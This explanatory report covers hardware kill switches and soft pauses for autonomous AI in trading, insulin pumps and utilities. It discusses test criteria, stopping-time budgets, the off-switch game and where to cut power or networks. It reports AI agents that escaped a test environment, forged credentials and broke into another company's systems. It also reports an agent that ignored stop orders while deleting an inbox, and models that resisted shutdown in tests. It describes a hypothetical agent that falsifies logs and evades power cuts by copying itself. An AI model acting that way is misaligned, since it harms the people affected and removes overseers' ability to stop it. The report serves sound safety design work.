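# Hardware kill switches for autonomous AI in finance, healthcare and infrastructure: requirements, design, retrofit and mandates

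## What a hardware kill switch is and why it is being asked for

A hardware kill switch for artificial intelligence (AI) is a physical means for people to stop an AI system that the system itself cannot block or undo. The idea comes from heavy industry, where refineries and chemical plants use emergency shutdown systems to halt a process when conditions become dangerous. *AI Kill Switches*, a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), defines the term broadly enough to cover both settings, as something that lets an organisation quickly shut down the processes it believes are contributing to a harmful event.

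When AI systems mostly answered questions, a person could ignore an answer they disliked. Some systems now place share orders, set drug doses or help run power and water plants, and in 2026 American lawmakers began proposing laws that would guarantee a way to stop the most powerful ones. Whether a switch does good or harm depends heavily on what happens in the minutes after somebody presses it, because a patient still needs insulin after the dosing software shuts down, and a city still needs water.

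### The basic terms

An autonomous AI system takes actions with real effects without a person approving each one. A chatbot that drafts a payment instruction meets this definition only if it also has the authority to send the money. In finance, the usual word is "agent". *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, written by Ruppert for FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, describes agents as programs that plan, decide and act towards a goal without predefined rules. The definition here is wider because the authority to act is what matters for a kill switch. It includes a fairly simple dosing algorithm if the algorithm gives the doses itself.

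A hardware kill switch is a stop mechanism that works through physical circuits or dedicated chips and does not depend on any software the AI can reach. The simplest version is a wall button wired to a relay (an electrically operated switch) in a machine's power supply line. Pressing the button breaks the circuit without using any software, so the AI has no program to alter.

A soft pause stops an AI system through ordinary software, such as a pause button in an app, a setting that turns a feature off, or an access key that an administrator can revoke. Products sold as kill switches are often soft pauses. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes one from MuleSoft, a Salesforce company, which blocks the credentials that an AI agent needs to continue its task. Such a tool may work very well, but only as long as the software behind it keeps working and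 the agent cannot interfere with it.

The cut point is where a stop acts. It may be the power supply, the chip, the network connection, the credentials or the equipment that the AI controls. Feldgoise and colleagues point out that each of these has its own owner, who may be neither the developer nor the user of the AI, and that a stop at any of them can be narrow or broad. Disconnecting one chip and disconnecting a whole data centre are both hardware stops, but they cause very different amounts of collateral damage.

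The safe state is the condition in which the controlled process does the least harm. Switching off puts a bench saw in its safe state, but not an aircraft in flight. A fallback controller is the simpler, trusted controller or procedure that takes over when people cut the AI out. It can be a thermostat, a fixed schedule, or a trained person with a checklist.

### Three running cases

**An AI agent sending orders to a stock exchange.** In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood (2026) let customers connect AI agents they chose to dedicated trading accounts, at first for shares only. The agent can place orders without the customer's direct input on each one. Customers had opened more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, according to The Information, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. Many seemed to be using them for experiments or research rather than serious trading. Robinhood's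 later product page, *Put institutional power to work*, lists approval of each trade as the default setting, so an account does not meet the definition of autonomy until the customer turns approvals off. Ruppert includes "trade execution agents" among the types that brokerages themselves are beginning to explore.

The agent controls a stream of orders and, through it, a position, meaning the shares or contracts that the account holds. Robinhood offers a soft pause through a one-tap disconnect, and warns in its disclosures that AI-driven strategies may be hard to stop in real time. "Off" has a more precise meaning at an exchange. The *Kill Switch* function at CME Group, the Chicago derivatives exchange operator, blocks new orders in under a second and cancels orders already waiting in the market, although the cancellations can take longer. It does not cancel some waiting orders when the market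 is closed or within 30 seconds of opening. This too is software, but it runs on the exchange's side of the connection. Blocking new orders and cancelling waiting ones would also make sense for shares.

None of those steps sells what the agent has already bought. In the best-known example, which predates AI agents, a faulty order router at the broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders into the market in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 while trying to fill 212 customer orders, the US securities regulator found (SEC, 2013). Knight ended up with several billion dollars of positions it did not want, and City AM's *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* reports that it lost more than $460 million unloading them. Stopping the router in the first minute would have kept the positions small, but by the forty-fifth minute Knight already held nearly all of them.

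The same thing happens on a small scale. In an account on NexusFi, a community site for traders, an automatic kill switch fired during a central bank announcement. The exchange rejected the sell order, the trading program shut itself down, and the owner was left with 14 futures contracts and nothing managing them. This is one trader's anecdote, but the mechanism is plausible. A bad stop hurts the account's owner first, and it also hurts others in the market if the forced sale is large enough to move prices.

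Some insulin pumps are run by an AI controller. People with type 1 diabetes cannot make the insulin they need to control their blood glucose, so they need a steady background supply, called basal insulin, and extra doses at meals. An automated pump reads a glucose sensor on the body and adjusts the supply every few minutes. The FDA, the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, says the software of one such system, the iLet Bionic Pancreas, independently determines and commands every basal, correction and meal dose. The user enters a body weight at the start and announces meals. The algorithm is far simpler than a large language model, but it acts on a human body all day without anyone approving each dose.

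Turning off the algorithm while the pump keeps running may be harmless for a while, but cutting the pump's power stops the insulin. The Omnipod 5, a rival system, lets the user turn the algorithm off, according to an FDA review. The pump then delivers insulin on a programme that the user or a clinician has set, which is a simple form of fallback controller.

Pumps differ a good deal in what they do when they lose their sensor. ADCES (2026), an American association of diabetes educators, published a comparison in July. The t:slim X2 returns to preset rates after 20 minutes without readings. The iLet has no manual mode. It can keep dosing for up to 72 hours if the user types in blood glucose values, but after that it can't deliver insulin until the sensor is back. An iLet user therefore needs a separate supply of insulin and another way to take it as a final fallback. A rule that said only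 "every pump must let the patient turn the AI off" would be safe for the t:slim X2 but risky for the iLet.

Stopping an insulin pump at the wrong time can harm the patient, because too little insulin for too long can lead to diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood that can kill. In 2024 a crashing phone app drained the batteries of t:slim X2 pumps until some shut down, and the FDA counted 224 injuries by mid-April of that year, as reported in *More Than 200 Insulin Pump Users Injured After App Causes Malfunction*. Two years later a software fault made another pump, the Tandem Mobi, report a motor failure that had not happened and stop delivering insulin. Engineers would call this a false stop, meaning a shutdown when none was needed. Mugglehead's *FDA issues recall notice for Tandem Mobi insulin pumps* reports four serious injuries and more than 17,700 pumps with the faulty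 software. Nobody had pressed a kill switch in either case, but a badly designed switch that stopped a pump would affect the patient in much the same way. People would want a switch in the first place because too much insulin can also kill.

**An AI system setting breakers and valves for a utility.** Breakers connect and disconnect power lines and generators, and valves start and stop the flow of water and gas. The computers that run this equipment are called operational technology. AI is increasingly common in these systems, in sectors including energy and water treatment, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology*. This case assumes that the AI operates the equipment itself. An AI that only recommends settings to a control room doesn't need this kind of switch, because a person makes the decision.

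In December 2025, the cybersecurity agencies CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, with their partners, issued *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Two of the risks it names are that an AI's model of the plant can drift, gradually ceasing to match the real process, and that the AI can bypass a safety process. Either would be a reason to disconnect the AI.

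Deciding what "off" should mean is harder. Opening every breaker would black out the customers behind them, including hospitals. Leaving every breaker and valve in its current position is better for a few minutes but then gets worse, because demand changes and a tank with an open inlet eventually overflows. The usual sensible answer is to hand control to conventional automation and control room staff. SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems* reports that the guidance ends by stressing human decision-making and failsafe mechanisms. But according to Digital Watch, the guidance also warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills of the people who work with it. An operator who has not balanced a network by hand for three years is a weaker fallback than the plan assumes, which puts the public at risk.

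### Why the demand grew in 2026

The immediate reason for the demand was an incident that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026. OpenAI said that AI models it was testing internally had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) dates the announcement to 21 July and the introduction of the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, to 23 July. Other bills and an executive order in California have since taken up the idea.

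The bill's sponsors also gave a broader reason. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), Lieu argued that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, and named financial transactions and transport systems as examples. The release also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. That figure comes from people promoting the bill, and it is easy to support an off-switch before considering what it would shut down. But other polling also shows public concern about AI. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) cites a separate poll, taken after the summer's incidents, in which half of American adults wanted AI development paused.

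Some companies already ask AI vendors to write kill-switch terms into contracts, says Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. These customers run the vendor's AI on computers that they do not own and may never see, so they cannot unplug it themselves. Even the vendor may have no single plug to pull, since a powerful AI system runs across many machines at once. Bhargava also expects resistance to the bill, because kill switches are costly to build and much existing technology lacks them.

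OpenAI responded to the incident with a monitoring procedure. As Axios describes it, an automated monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Half an hour may be reasonable in a laboratory, but a trading system running at Knight Capital's average rate of roughly 1,500 orders a second would send more than 2.6 million orders in that time.

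The July incident involved a developer's own models, and the House bill puts its duties mainly on the largest developers, whereas the three cases concern organisations that use developers' models, such as a hospital or a water company. This difference matters for drafting rules. If a government ordered a developer to shut down a widely used model, every organisation that had built on it would lose the service at once, whether or not its own system had misbehaved. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that such a shutdown could disrupt daily operations around the world and urges organisations to plan for it. Hospitals and other users therefore have a greater need for a fallback if the developer has a kill switch.

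### Four questions, in order

Anyone specifying, judging or legislating for a kill switch needs to answer four questions in order, because each answer limits the next.

1. **What must stop?** It might be the AI's computation, its ability to send commands, or the physical process that it controls. In the insulin case the commands must stop and the insulin usually must not.
2. **Where should the cut be?** The right cut point stops the thing identified in the first answer and as little else as possible. Cutting power to the pump would silence the dosing algorithm and would also stop the motor that the patient depends on.
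3. **What takes over?** The fallback can use only what the cut leaves working. A utility that disconnects its control network to isolate an AI may find that its operators have lost their view of the valves too.
4. **Who may press?** The cost of pressing wrongly should decide this, and nobody can estimate that cost before settling the other three. CME Group gives the power to administrators at the clearing firm, at the executing firm and at the exchange itself. The House bill would give the Secretary of Homeland Security authority to order a shutdown, while a patient wearing a pump may have to decide alone, at night, with a falling glucose reading.

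## What an irrevocable override requires and how a pause feature differs

Whoever presses the switch needs the system to stay stopped. Calling such a stop "irrevocable" can mean two things, which lead to very different designs. One is that nobody can ever restart the system, as when a fuse burns out inside a chip. A hospital that stopped its dosing system by mistake would then have to buy a new one, and staff who knew this would hesitate to press the switch.

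A useful definition of an irrevocable override is a human stop that the AI cannot refuse, delay or reverse, and that authorised people can lift only by a separate deliberate act. The restart needs as much care as the stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, during the July breach of Hugging Face, one agent paused because the attack seemed to lie outside its task. Another agent then posted the word GO on a shared message board, and the paused agent took this as authorisation and carried on. Nobody had pressed a kill switch, but a stop that any message can lift would fail in the same way. The restart has to come by a route that no AI can use, such as a key that a person turns at a panel.

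### Six properties and their tests

The definition consists of six properties. A supplier can claim any of them, so each needs a test that an inspector can run.

The switch must work without the AI's software, power supply or credentials. TechTarget recommends keeping a kill switch outside the agent's reasoning loop, but a separate program may still depend on computers and accounts that the AI can reach. In July, OpenAI's agents forged administrator credentials for one of the company's internal services and later gained administrator access to a research cluster, a group of linked computers. They could have interfered with a stop command that relied on that cluster's administrator accounts. To test independence, the inspector gives a human tester every account and network connection that the AI has, plus administrator rights on the AI's own machines, and asks the tester to block or reverse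 the stop. The inspector then crashes the AI's software, cuts its power and presses the switch again, and the stop should work every time.

A latching stop stays in force until someone resets it by hand. This is hard to achieve in computing because the software that manages large clusters commonly treats a stopped program as a crash and starts a new copy. Testers should trigger the stop and then try everything that might accidentally restart the system, including releasing the button, restoring the power, rebooting the servers and letting scheduled jobs come due, to confirm that nothing restarts. Even after an authorised person resets the switch, the AI should stay off until somebody gives a separate start command.

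Loss of power or signal should also stop the AI. An ordinary "off" command can't get through if the cable is cut. A dead-man's switch avoids this problem by letting the AI run only while it keeps receiving fresh permission, and proposals for AI chips that need a valid licence use the same idea. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a software version, a central system that tracks and stops models across the company's research computers and halts their output if Control Room itself goes down. An inspector can test a switch by unplugging the signal cable, then the switch's own power, and timing how long the AI continues to act.

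The drawback is more false stops, since a loose cable now disables the AI. That is tolerable only where the fallback controller can manage the process without it. A stop should end the AI's control over the process, but not necessarily the process itself. For example, an insulin pump that loses contact with its switch should return to its preset programme and keep pumping.

A stop has to cover every copy of the AI, every helper agent it has launched and every action it has queued, such as a scheduled payment, because any of these could carry on the work after one program stops. The July agents, for example, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, so ending the test at OpenAI might not have ended everything they had started elsewhere. To test the switch, the inspector starts several copies on different machines, queues harmless marked actions for a few minutes later, presses the switch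 and checks that none of the marked actions take effect. This test will miss a copy that nobody knows about, so the inspector should also check the operator's list of copies against network records and cloud bills.

The stopping time needs a stated maximum, because a stop can take much longer than average when the system is under strain. TechTarget calls for results in fractions of a second, while Control Room halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The inspector presses the switch repeatedly when the system is busiest and compares the slowest stop with the supplier's stated maximum.

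Finally, operators need proof that the stop took effect. Feldgoise and colleagues list verification among the questions to settle before anyone orders a shutdown. The proof has to come from something other than the AI, such as a position sensor on a valve, a current meter on a supply line or an exchange's own record of orders. A good test is to disconnect the stopping mechanism without telling the operators, then press the button. If the panel still shows "stopped", it is only displaying the button's position.

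### The time budget

A switch can pass all six tests and still be too slow. The condition it has to meet is:

**detection + decision + actuation + run-down < time to unacceptable harm**

Detection runs from the first harmful command to the alarm, and decision runs from the alarm to the moment a person or system triggers the stop. Actuation is the time the switch then takes to end the AI's control. Run-down is the time the physical process then takes to reach its safe state, for example while a valve closes. The total time starts at the harmful command. A supplier who measures it from the alarm leaves out detection, which may be the longest part.

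Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a pressurised tank, and the tank passes its safe limit 60 seconds after a wrong command. The figures below are hypothetical, except for the 35 seconds in the last column, which comes from Control Room.

| Stage (seconds) | Operator presses a button | Automatic trip | Automatic trip with a 35-second stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Decision | 30 | 1 | 1 |
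| Actuation | 2 | 2 | 35 |
| Run-down | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| **Total** | **57** | **28** | **61** |
| Margin | 3 | 32 | −1 |

The operator's button meets the 60-second limit on paper, but an inspector should reject it as the only protection because an operator who needs 34 seconds instead of 30 misses the limit. Detection, actuation and run-down together take 27 seconds, so a designer who wants a 10-second margin can give the operator only 23 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and act.

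The automatic trip leaves plenty of time. People still make the decision, but in advance, when they choose the pressure that triggers the trip. The button remains useful for problems that the sensors do not detect. The last column shows that a stop that is fast by one standard can be useless by another. It is not a criticism of Control Room, which OpenAI built for research computers rather than valves.

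The slowest stage can also shift from detecting a problem to stopping the agent. OpenAI's agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to uncover their activity came on 19 July. Detection was much faster in a later incident. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes how an agent in a closed training environment reached an outside chatbot on 20 September. The alarm went off roughly 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through, and an employee responded within another three. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff had to end it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

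OpenAI's written procedure would not have guaranteed a quick stop either. Fortune (2026) reports that the monitoring tools are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. Staff then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm once they receive it, so an hour can pass between detection and the pause.

Some processes take longer to run down after being stopped than the time limit allows, so no switch can meet it. Insulin keeps lowering blood glucose for hours after a pump delivers it, so stopping the pump after a large overdose cannot prevent the fall. The protection has to be a cap on the dose, applied before the pump delivers the insulin.

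### How soft pauses measure up

The simplest soft pause is the stop button or typed command in an agent product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of AI agents in use, records emergency stop and shutdown controls, among other features. Many of the systems have no documented way to shut down a rogue agent, according to a ZDNET summary of the research on beSpacific.

A typed command can fail even when the user is an expert. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. It began wiping the inbox. Tom's Hardware reports that Yue ordered it to stop twice before ending its processes by hand at the computer. She compared the dash to the machine to "defusing a bomb" (Goldman, 2026). The agent had to interpret her typed orders. Ending the processes was also a software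 stop, but it didn't depend on the agent's interpretation.

The other common kinds are key revocation and the feature flag, a setting that a program checks before it uses a function. OpenAI has the more ambitious goal of fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe problems. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company told members of Congress it was building automated shutdown. OpenAI told them this less than three weeks before the automatic stop failed in September. Control Room is the most developed part of this effort that OpenAI has described.

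The table judges typical versions of each. A careful designer can do better than some of these entries.

| Property | Stop button or command | Feature flag | Key revocation | OpenAI's automatic shutdown, with Control Room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | No, if the agent has to interpret the command | Weak if the AI can change the setting | Good if another organisation checks the keys | Partial: separate from the model, but still software |
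| Latching | Weak: a new message or scheduled task may restart the work | Holds until someone, or some program, changes the setting | Holds for that key, but the agent may have others | Depends on staff rules about who may approve a restart |
| Stops on lost signal | Usually no | Usually no: programs often keep the last setting | Only if keys expire quickly | Yes, if Control Room itself goes down |
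| Coverage | Often one session | Every copy that checks the flag | Every copy using the key, but not actions already accepted | Research workloads, but not actions already sent outside |
| Bounded time | Rarely guaranteed | Depends on how often programs check | Depends on how often services check | 35 seconds after the decision |
| Proof of effect | Often only the product's own display | Shows the setting, not the behaviour | Services can log refused requests | The system tracks workloads, but outside effects need a separate check |

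Key revocation comes closest to a hard stop when the service receiving the key checks whether it is still valid. A bank, for example, can refuse a cancelled key without the agent's cooperation. But cancelling one key leaves an agent's other credentials working, and the July agents collected credentials as they went.

Soft pauses can be very precise, and they are easy to reverse. MuleSoft's product can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. In July 2026 OpenAI described a monitor that pauses a long-running session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. According to TechTarget, some pauses can also hold a queue of transactions without crashing the agent, and it may then be possible to roll files or databases back to an earlier state. An operator who can undo a pause in seconds will use it on suspicion alone,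 which is often when stopping does the most good.

Soft pauses are also fast, mainly because they can be triggered remotely. A relay acts in a fraction of a second too, but someone may have to walk to the button, while software can pause a thousand machines in different cities.

It is sensible to try the soft pause first and keep a hard stop as a backup. In the tank example, the automatic system could send a soft pause at second 11 and allow five seconds for a response. If the valve's position sensor shows no response by second 16, the relay trips, and the valve closes 17 seconds later. The total is then 33 seconds, well inside the limit. On most occasions the soft pause would work, and nobody would have to reset a latched switch. The relay must not wait for the software to report that the soft pause failed, since a crashed program cannot send a report.

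### Why designers cannot count on cooperation

A soft pause would be enough for many uses if an AI could be relied on to accept every stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known mathematical argument that an AI might accept being stopped, using a game designed to study when a machine has a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The game has one machine and one human. The machine is considering an action that is worth U to the human. U may be positive or negative, and the machine does not know which, but its only goal is to make the outcome as good as possible for the human. It has three options:

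- bypass the switch and act, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it, for U, or press the switch, for 0

A perfectly rational human allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative. Waiting for the human is worth E[max(U, 0)], where E is the average over the machine's probability distribution for U. Choosing alone is worth max(E[U], 0), because the machine must decide while U is uncertain. Waiting is therefore always worth at least as much as choosing alone.

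Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to U being +10 and 0.4 to U being −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human blocks the bad case. The machine therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone, even though nobody programmed it to value obedience.

The result weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. At an error rate of 10%, that is 5, still well above the 2 from disabling the switch. The two options are equal at 40%. At 50%, deferring is worth only 1, so the machine serves its goal better by disabling the switch.

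The more certain a machine is, the less it gains from deferring. For a machine that is 99% sure that U is +10, the expected value is 9.8 for acting and 9.9 for deferring to a perfect human. If the human is wrong 2% of the time, the value of deferring drops to 9.7, which is worse than acting. In this example, a machine that favours acting gains from deferring only while the human's error rate is lower than the machine's estimate of the chance that its plan is bad. If the machine has no doubt, deferring to a perfect human is only as good as acting, and any human error makes it worse. The machine's confidence may be mistaken, and people most need to be able to stop a system when it is confidently wrong.

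Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a more general version. If the machine's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

**Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)**

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows the action, π′(U) is how steeply that probability rises with U, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The gain grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how reliably the human allows good actions and stops bad ones. It shrinks when the machine's estimate of U is far from zero and the human is likely to overrule it. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

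Designers could try to solve the problem by making the machine very uncertain, but the paper finds that a machine produces less value when it doubts its estimates more than the evidence warrants. The loss is greater when the machine has more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms that some uncertainty is necessary when the human is fallible, but it may not be sufficient.

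The original game also assumes that the machine can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with another source, the machine might gain by disabling the switch, learning what it needs and then deciding. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a machine can have a reason to disable its switch even when the human is perfectly rational, if the two have different information. Such differences are ordinary in a control room, where the AI may be reading hundreds of sensors while the operator looks at one alarm. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites related work by Milli and colleagues, who found that a machine acting on a fallible person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one that follows literal orders. That may be fine for low-stakes choices, but it is a poor principle for an emergency stop, because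 the machine's model of those preferences may be what has gone wrong.

Existing systems give no grounds for relying on cooperation either. In tests, some AI models have resisted shutdown even when explicitly told to allow it, Kelly reports in a blog post for the software vendor Waxell. Simpler systems, such as an insulin-dosing algorithm, do not reason about their switches, but they can crash or freeze in a way that makes a software stop ineffective.

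*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) is one attempt to build the cooperation in. It sets out goals that guarantee a machine will accept shutdown in an adapted, single-round version of the game, even when the human and the machine see different things. The proof applies only to a machine that has those goals. An inspector can test a relay by disconnecting it, but developers have no reliable way to confirm that a large language model has the goals they tried to train into it.

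## Choosing where to cut: power, chips, network, credentials or equipment

A relay works regardless of a model's goals, but a designer still has to choose which circuit it opens. Feldgoise and colleagues sort the options into levels, from the chips and buildings an AI needs to the software and communications it acts through. They advise looking for the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will halt the incident. If someone is misusing a commercial model over the internet, the developer can block that person's address or account. Stopping an agent that has escaped from a test environment without its operator's knowledge may require several broad cuts, which the owners of the affected systems would have to coordinate.

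The table compares the five cut points. Power has two rows because disconnecting a building from the grid and pressing the emergency button in its computer room have very different effects. The speeds are rough and don't include the time people need to decide.

| Cut point | What it interrupts | Who controls it | Speed | What else stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, at the grid connection | Electricity from the utility | Utility or grid operator | A fraction of a second | Little, if the backup works | The AI, on batteries and generators |
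| Power, in the computer room | Electricity to every machine, including from batteries | Data centre operator | About a second | Every other program in the room, and usually the cooling | Copies in other buildings, and commands already sent |
| Chips | Computation on chosen processors | Data centre operator, possibly the chip maker | Under a second to minutes, depending on design | Other work on the same chips | Copies on other chips, and commands already sent |
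| Network | Data going in and out | Site operator and internet carriers | Under a second for one cable, far longer for many carriers | Anything else on the same connection, such as remote monitoring | The AI's computation, and any path that people missed |
| Credentials | Permission to use accounts and services | Whoever checks the credentials, such as a bank | Seconds to hours | Other programs that share the credential | The AI's computation, its other credentials, and actions already accepted |
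| Equipment | Commands to a pump, valve or exchange | Hospital, utility, broker or device maker | A fraction of a second with a relay | Other commands on the same link | The physical process, the AI's computation, and its other channels |

### Cutting the grid connection

*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab, examines whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting its electricity. It concludes that they could not do so quickly within the law and that the grid is at best a weak backstop. It places grid disconnection last in an escalating series of six responses because it is the most costly and least precise.

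1. The developer, or the company using the AI, detects the problem. This fails if the AI hides its activity or nobody is watching closely enough.
2. The developer or cloud provider disconnects the AI from the network or revokes its credentials. This fails if the agent has credentials that nobody knows about.
3. The developer shuts down the model. This fails if copies are running on machines the developer does not control.
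4. The data centre operator shuts down the building. The operator may be unwilling, unreachable or compromised, and a court order takes time.
5. Authorities compel internet carriers, internet exchanges and the data centre to disconnect the AI. One missed path defeats this, and the legal powers are untested or poorly suited to the job.
6. The utility, grid operator or government cuts the electricity. This fails if backup power keeps the building running or the agent has access to computers abroad.

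Officials would need to cut power at the grid only after every other safeguard on the list had failed. Colgan and colleagues argue that these failures would not be independent. A capable AI could deceive or coerce the people who would order a shutdown, compromise the computers that would carry it out and send the computers' operators false monitoring data. Because one cause could defeat every safeguard at once, the chance of joint failure could be higher than the one in 10,000 expected from four independent safeguards that each fail one time in ten.

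In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a leading model into an agent for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent gains access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials for itself, begins extracting payments described as consulting fees and gives the firm false logs. Cutting the power looks attractive because the agent is running on identifiable hardware and the model's developer has no control over either.

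Engineers design data centres to survive power cuts. Batteries take over almost instantly, and generators start before the batteries run down. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Northern Virginia, which has an enormous cluster of data centres, is an example.

On 10 July 2024 a lightning strike caused a grid fault lasting less than a tenth of a second, according to the National Laboratory of the Rockies. Protection systems at dozens of data centres treated the dip in voltage as an outage and moved about 1,500 megawatts (MW) of demand to backup power. Most of that demand stayed off the grid for hours. According to POWER Magazine, equipment inside the data centres counts voltage disturbances, typically disconnects from the grid after three within a minute, and then holds the building on backup until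 someone reconnects it by hand. This equipment acts as a latching switch that keeps the computers running.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, after a conductor pulled loose from a power line. According to Wharton's *Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), data centres first moved 2,970 MW to backup power. The sudden drop in demand raised the grid's voltage, which caused more sites to switch over about a minute later. The data centres returned to the grid within 30 minutes, but they could probably have stayed off much longer. Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*, citing Virginia's environment department, reports that data centres in the same area used backup power for several days after a substation fire in 2025.

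Some sites have their own power plants. One is a gas-powered xAI data centre that the US Defense Department calls critical to national security (DiGangi, 2026, *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit*). An official who wanted to shut down such a site might have to find the gas shutoff valve and also overrule another part of the government. It is unclear how common these sites will become, given the doubts about their reliability and cost described in *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (Axios, 2026).

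Disconnecting a large data centre also disturbs the grid. Generators suddenly produce more power than customers use, so voltage and frequency rise. In the July 2026 event, which involved a total of about 3,800 MW, the frequency reached 60.092 hertz, above the normal 60. PJM, the regional grid operator, brought the imbalance back within limits in nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. A cut of this size therefore seems manageable, but an order covering many more sites would need to disconnect them in stages, which would give an agent more time to act.

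The legal route may be slower than any of this. American electricity law does not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, let alone one whose computers are harming people thousands of miles away (Heatmap News, *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI*, 2026). Authorities might eventually get a court order, but the agent could copy itself elsewhere while they waited. Existing emergency powers mostly deal with shortages. Federal emergency orders have generally let power plants run as much as they can (Spotlight PA, 2026). In October federal regulators rejected PJM's plan to cut power to some large data centres during shortfalls (SEJ, *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers*, 2026).

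These legal problems arise when a government wants to stop somebody else's computers. A hospital that runs an AI on a server in its own basement can switch it off without asking a court. Colgan and colleagues exclude ordinary system failures from their study partly because those systems still have owners whom officials can order to act. Their pessimism about the grid is convincing, but it has little bearing on a switch that an organisation installs on its own equipment.

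*There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* argues for keeping power controls anyway, because people can copy a model but cannot easily move a site that draws hundreds of megawatts, and because power controls may fail for different reasons from software controls. This argument is good for the giant sites where companies train models, but weaker for agents already in use. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the agent could be in a much smaller building that nobody is watching.

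### The emergency button in the computer room

Many American computer rooms already have a switch that disconnects the battery backup as well as the main supply. The National Electrical Code is a model code that states and cities adopt as law. Its Article 645 lets designers use more flexible wiring for computer equipment if they provide a way to disconnect all the electronic equipment in a room or zone, including its battery backup and dedicated cooling. The switch is usually a red button near an exit that trips breakers, which stay open until someone resets them. Its main purpose is to protect people during a fire, especially firefighters, who need to know that the equipment has no power.

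A properly wired button would also stop any AI in the room within about a second, and the AI's software could not block it. But it would stop everything else in the room too, and the sudden loss of power can corrupt data. A hospital that keeps its patient records and its dosing AI in the same room would lose both.

People sometimes press these buttons by accident, in some cases because they mistake them for door releases. In January 2005 the blogging service LiveJournal went offline after someone pressed the button at its Seattle data centre. Reliable public figures are scarce, so the rate of accidental stops is uncertain. Covers and clear labels help prevent them. Many operators avoid having a button by wiring the room under the code's ordinary rules, and newer editions let some critical sites omit the remote control if they have approved procedures and trained staff on hand. A legislator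 therefore cannot assume that a particular data centre has a button.

### Copies in other places

Even a kill switch that completely cuts off an AI system in one room leaves copies running elsewhere. Companies often run important services in several regions so that a fire or flood at one site does not interrupt them. Software called a load balancer checks every few seconds whether each site is responding. When a site stops responding, whether because of a fire or a kill switch, the load balancer sends its work to the others, a process known as failover.

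Suppose an AI service runs at three identical sites, each using 60% of its capacity, and an operator cuts the power to one. The other two take over its work and run at 90%, so the AI does as much as before even though a third of the machines are off.

A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, which discusses financial systems, notes that tasks already in a queue may also continue. The article warns that trading, settlement and market-data systems may share the building. A cut at one site could therefore leave the AI running on its backups and take down a smaller service that has none.

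The operator can avoid this by disabling failover before cutting the power, or by cutting power to every site at once. Both methods require an accurate list of sites, and the first also relies on software to disable failover. Neither helps with an agent that has copied itself to machines nobody knows about. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that some agents seem able to move quickly to almost any device, and that pulling the plug is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can find it and issue an order.

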